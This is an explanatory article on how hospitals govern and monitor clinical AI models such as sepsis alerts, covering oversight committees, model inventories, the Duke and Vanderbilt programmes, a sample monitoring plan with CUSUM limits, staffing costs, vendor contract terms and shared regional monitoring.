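In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one party as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special committee (66%) and department leaders (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this with the "three lines of defence" in banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. The comparison is generous to hospitals, because each line in a bank has its own task. If four parties share one task, each can assume that another has done it.

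*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends a named clinical owner as well as an oversight committee. For a sepsis model, the clinical owner could be a senior doctor or nurse from the wards that receive the alerts. The clinical owner decides whether the alerts are still worth the work they create, and can stop them. A technical owner, usually an analyst, maintains the data feeds, logs, charts and version records. Each owner needs a deputy because a feed can fail during a holiday.

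The committee approves, reviews and retires models. Before a model launches, the committee should agree on its purpose, the patients it covers, its prohibited uses, the measures to monitor and the procedure for updates. It also needs the power to overrule a model's supporters. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, a chapter of an online handbook for academic hospitals, recommends that the central group be able to shut down a failing tool without the consent of the department that requested it. That seems right, because a department that has spent two years on a model will find it hard to judge it impartially.

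Feng and colleagues propose a dedicated unit for this work, modelled on hospitals' existing quality departments. It would include clinicians, managers, IT staff, model developers and biostatisticians. Smaller hospitals could give the work to their quality department, whose staff may already use control charts to track infections.

None of these people can monitor a model they don't know about. According to *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of health care IT executives, and the company Censinet found that 84% of American health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of the tools in clinical use. An up-to-date spreadsheet would also work, so fewer health systems may lack a usable inventory than the 10% figure suggests.

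The inventory should list each model's version, owners, inputs, the patients it is approved for, its last review date and every place where staff can see its score. If the laboratory changes its creatinine units, an analyst can quickly find all the affected models. Susannah Rose of Vanderbilt gives a hypothetical example, reported by the Digital Medicine Society, of why it matters where a score appears. A model built to predict kidney function in very sick intensive care patients also appears in outpatients' records, where it makes a patient look healthier than they are and delays their care.

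### Duke and Vanderbilt

Duke Health requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* applies this to machine learning, tools based on guidelines, and simple rules agreed by clinicians. The broad scope is sensible because a points-based score, like a machine learning model, can fail when a data feed breaks.

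Duke's programme is called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Its committee includes leaders from nursing and innovation and the chairs of three subcommittees, which cover regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. The committee can hold a model back at a checkpoint as it moves through development or purchase, testing, demonstration and deployment. The testing phase includes a silent trial, as *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes. In 2022, the programme was overseeing 52 models, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

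Vanderbilt University Medical Center has concentrated on monitoring, which its researchers call *algorithmovigilance*, by analogy with the monitoring of drugs after approval. Its dashboard, VAMOS, shows each model's accuracy, fairness and drift. The team held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, built a working version and then interviewed eight more people about it (Vanderbilt University, *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, 2025). Users wanted summaries that they could expand for detail, which lets a nursing director and a statistician use the same screen.

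The two programmes address different weaknesses. A committee can judge whether a model is worth having but may meet too rarely to catch a sudden failure. A dashboard can show that failure immediately, though staff may still not act on it. *AEGIS*, which describes a competing automated system, classes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review. Its own system applies fixed numerical limits continuously. In a test on a sepsis model, the software sorted successive versions into four groups: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject.

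AEGIS compares each model version with both a safety floor and a fixed reference result, a practice worth copying even without the software. Comparing only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. If five updates each lower sensitivity by two percentage points, each loss looks acceptable, but together they take sensitivity from 60% to 50%.

### A one-page plan for a sepsis model

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* advises writing the monitoring plan before launch. The example plan here is for a hospital where the model produces 200 alerts a week, with a PPV of 20% and a sensitivity of 60%. The model alerts staff to adults on general wards who may be developing sepsis, so that they can be assessed at the bedside within 30 minutes. Staff must not use it to rule out sepsis, or for children or maternity patients.

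| Measure | How often | Limit that triggers action | Who acts, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs and data feeds | Every run | Two missed runs in a row, or a key input missing twice as often as usual | On-call IT analyst, within 1 hour |
| Alerts per 100 patients | Daily | 50% above or below forecast for two days | Technical owner, same day |
| Alerts assessed within 30 minutes | Monthly | 10 points below the level in the first three months | Clinical owner, within 2 weeks |
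| PPV | Weekly CUSUM chart | Running sum above 8 points | Technical owner, cause sought within 2 weeks |
| PPV, safety floor | Weekly | Below 10% over 200 alerts | Clinical owner, alerts paused the same day |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Every 100 sepsis cases | Below 0.8 or above 1.2 | Technical owner, within 2 weeks |
| Sensitivity | Every 100 sepsis cases | Below 50% | Both owners, within 1 week |
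| Sensitivity by patient group | Yearly | Gap of more than 10 points | Committee, next meeting |
| Unneeded antibiotics, intensive care transfers | Quarterly | Clear rise from before launch | Committee, next meeting |

Each month, a clinician also reads the charts of 20 randomly chosen alerts and of every patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly without one. If the alerts have to stop:

1. The clinical owner stops them without waiting for the committee. Out of hours, the senior doctor on duty can do so.
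2. The duty manager tells every ward within 30 minutes, and staff return to regular vital signs and a points-based score.
3. The technical owner keeps the model running silently, if the feeds work, and looks for the cause.
4. The committee allows a restart once the model meets its launch limits on recent patients. If it can't do so within three months, the committee decides whether to retire it.

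The limits don't all have the same support. Those for PPV, calibration and sensitivity are based partly on calculation. The PPV limit comes from the CUSUM example, and the limits for the observed-to-expected ratio match the variation expected from chance alone with 100 cases. With that many cases, a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% is about two standard deviations. But a hospital can't calculate whether a five-point fall in PPV is the one worth catching.

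The safety floor is a value judgement, because it assumes one true alert justifies nine false ones. The short warning times in the Boston study support a quick assessment, but they don't support choosing 30 minutes over 40.

Evidence from the first wave of COVID-19 also supports counting alerts per 100 patients. Total sepsis alerts rose 43%, which would not have crossed a 50% limit, but the rise in the share of patients with an alert would have.

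The rest is convention, including the 50% itself, the one-hour response, the review dates and the 10-point limit on the gap between groups. That limit has especially weak support, because chance could explain even P-WIN's much larger gap between white and Black patients. Crossing it is therefore only a reason to collect more data.

### What the plan costs

Software can do the daily checks. The remaining work takes 224 hours a year, about an eighth of a full-time job, if an analyst spends an hour a week on the monitoring charts, clinicians read 30 patient records a month at ten minutes each, each quarterly report takes eight hours, and there are four investigations a year of 20 hours each. This total excludes building the dashboard and repairing faults.

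At that rate, Duke's 52 models would need six or seven full-time staff. Many presumably need much less attention than a sepsis model, so a hospital should rank its models by the harm an unnoticed failure could do and give the most time to the top few. But a small hospital can't hire a data scientist for an eighth of full-time hours, and the person it would assign instead may already run the rest of its IT.

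### What the vendor should supply

The hospital remains responsible for monitoring a vendor's model but may depend on the vendor for everything it needs to do so. These terms are easiest to get before signing:

| Contract term | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every score, with its inputs, time and version number, in a form the hospital can export | Accuracy charts and investigation of single cases |
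| 30 days' notice of planned changes, and same-day notice of urgent repairs | A silent run of the new version beside the old one |
| The right to test the model on local patients before purchase and after each update | Local thresholds and a check on the vendor's claims |
| Validation documents and the right to an outside audit | Comparison of live accuracy with what the vendor promised |
| A named contact and a deadline for answering fault reports | A repair while the fault still matters |
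| The right to switch the model off without penalty | A decision based on patients instead of fees |

Clinical Leader (2026) recommends validation documents and audit rights for organisations that use AI in research on people. The case for both is at least as strong when a model is used in everyday care. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* also recommends that the hospital keep its own record of the deployed version, so it can notice a change the vendor forgot to announce.

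Vendors' duties after launch are still in dispute. In *‘AI is a living organism’*, Dyrda (2026) discussed them in October with the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. The title's comparison suits a model that its vendor keeps changing, but alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model surged when the patients changed, even though its weights were fixed. Contracts should therefore require vendors both to give notice of updates and to help investigate a decline in a model that nobody has changed.

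In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA represents physicians, who gain if others share the liability, but its position fits the evidence because, of the three, the bedside clinician is least able to see a model drift.

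### Voluntary standards

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They ask hospitals to set up formal governance, monitor quality continually, assess risk and bias, train staff, protect data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, and report safety events confidentially. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of AI governance frameworks, highlights the guidance's emphasis on multidisciplinary teams and on matching oversight to risk.

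The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set numerical limits like those in the plan. The two organisations also announced that a voluntary certification will follow. The certification would be more valuable if inspectors picked a live model from the inventory and asked for its latest accuracy chart, its owner's name and a record of what happened the last time it crossed a limit. Asking only to see a committee would be a weaker test, because most health systems could already show one.

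### Shared monitoring for small hospitals

A regional service could monitor the same model for many hospitals. Twenty small hospitals that each need 224 hours of staff time a year could share two or three full-time staff, including a statistician none of them could hire alone.

Pooling also detects shared faults sooner. If each hospital has 10 alerts a week, a CUSUM chart set to give one false alarm every 14 years would take about nine months to detect a fall in PPV from 20% to 15% at one hospital. If a vendor's update caused the same fall at all 20 hospitals, a chart of their combined 200 alerts a week would detect it in about four weeks.

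The nearest existing project is a network built around Vanderbilt's dashboard, which is now open source. Early adopters include UCSF, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. These are large academic systems with their own analysts, so their experience can't show whether the approach works for a 25-bed hospital. A small hospital would avoid the cost of building a dashboard but would still have to pay someone to read it.

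There are several objections to a shared service. Pooling data does little to reveal a fault at one site, because the combined average can hide it. Remote analysts won't hear that a ward has changed how it records temperatures, and they can't go to the ward to ask. Hospitals would have to agree on one definition of sepsis and send patient data outside, although most of the monitoring charts would need only scores, outcomes and a few input summaries. If the vendor ran the service, it would be judging its own product. A hospital that pays someone else to monitor its model may also stop checking the model itself.

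These objections are reasons to divide the work. The service can run the charts, while each hospital keeps a clinical owner who knows the wards, answers the service's calls and can stop the alerts. The contract should state how soon the service must call and what the hospital must do next. Funding is harder to solve, though Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI.

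Rose argues that no hospital should use an AI tool without some plan to evaluate and monitor it. That is a reasonable minimum for a sepsis model, even in the smallest hospital. A hospital that can neither monitor a model nor share the work can use NEWS instead and spend the money on staff to respond to its scores.
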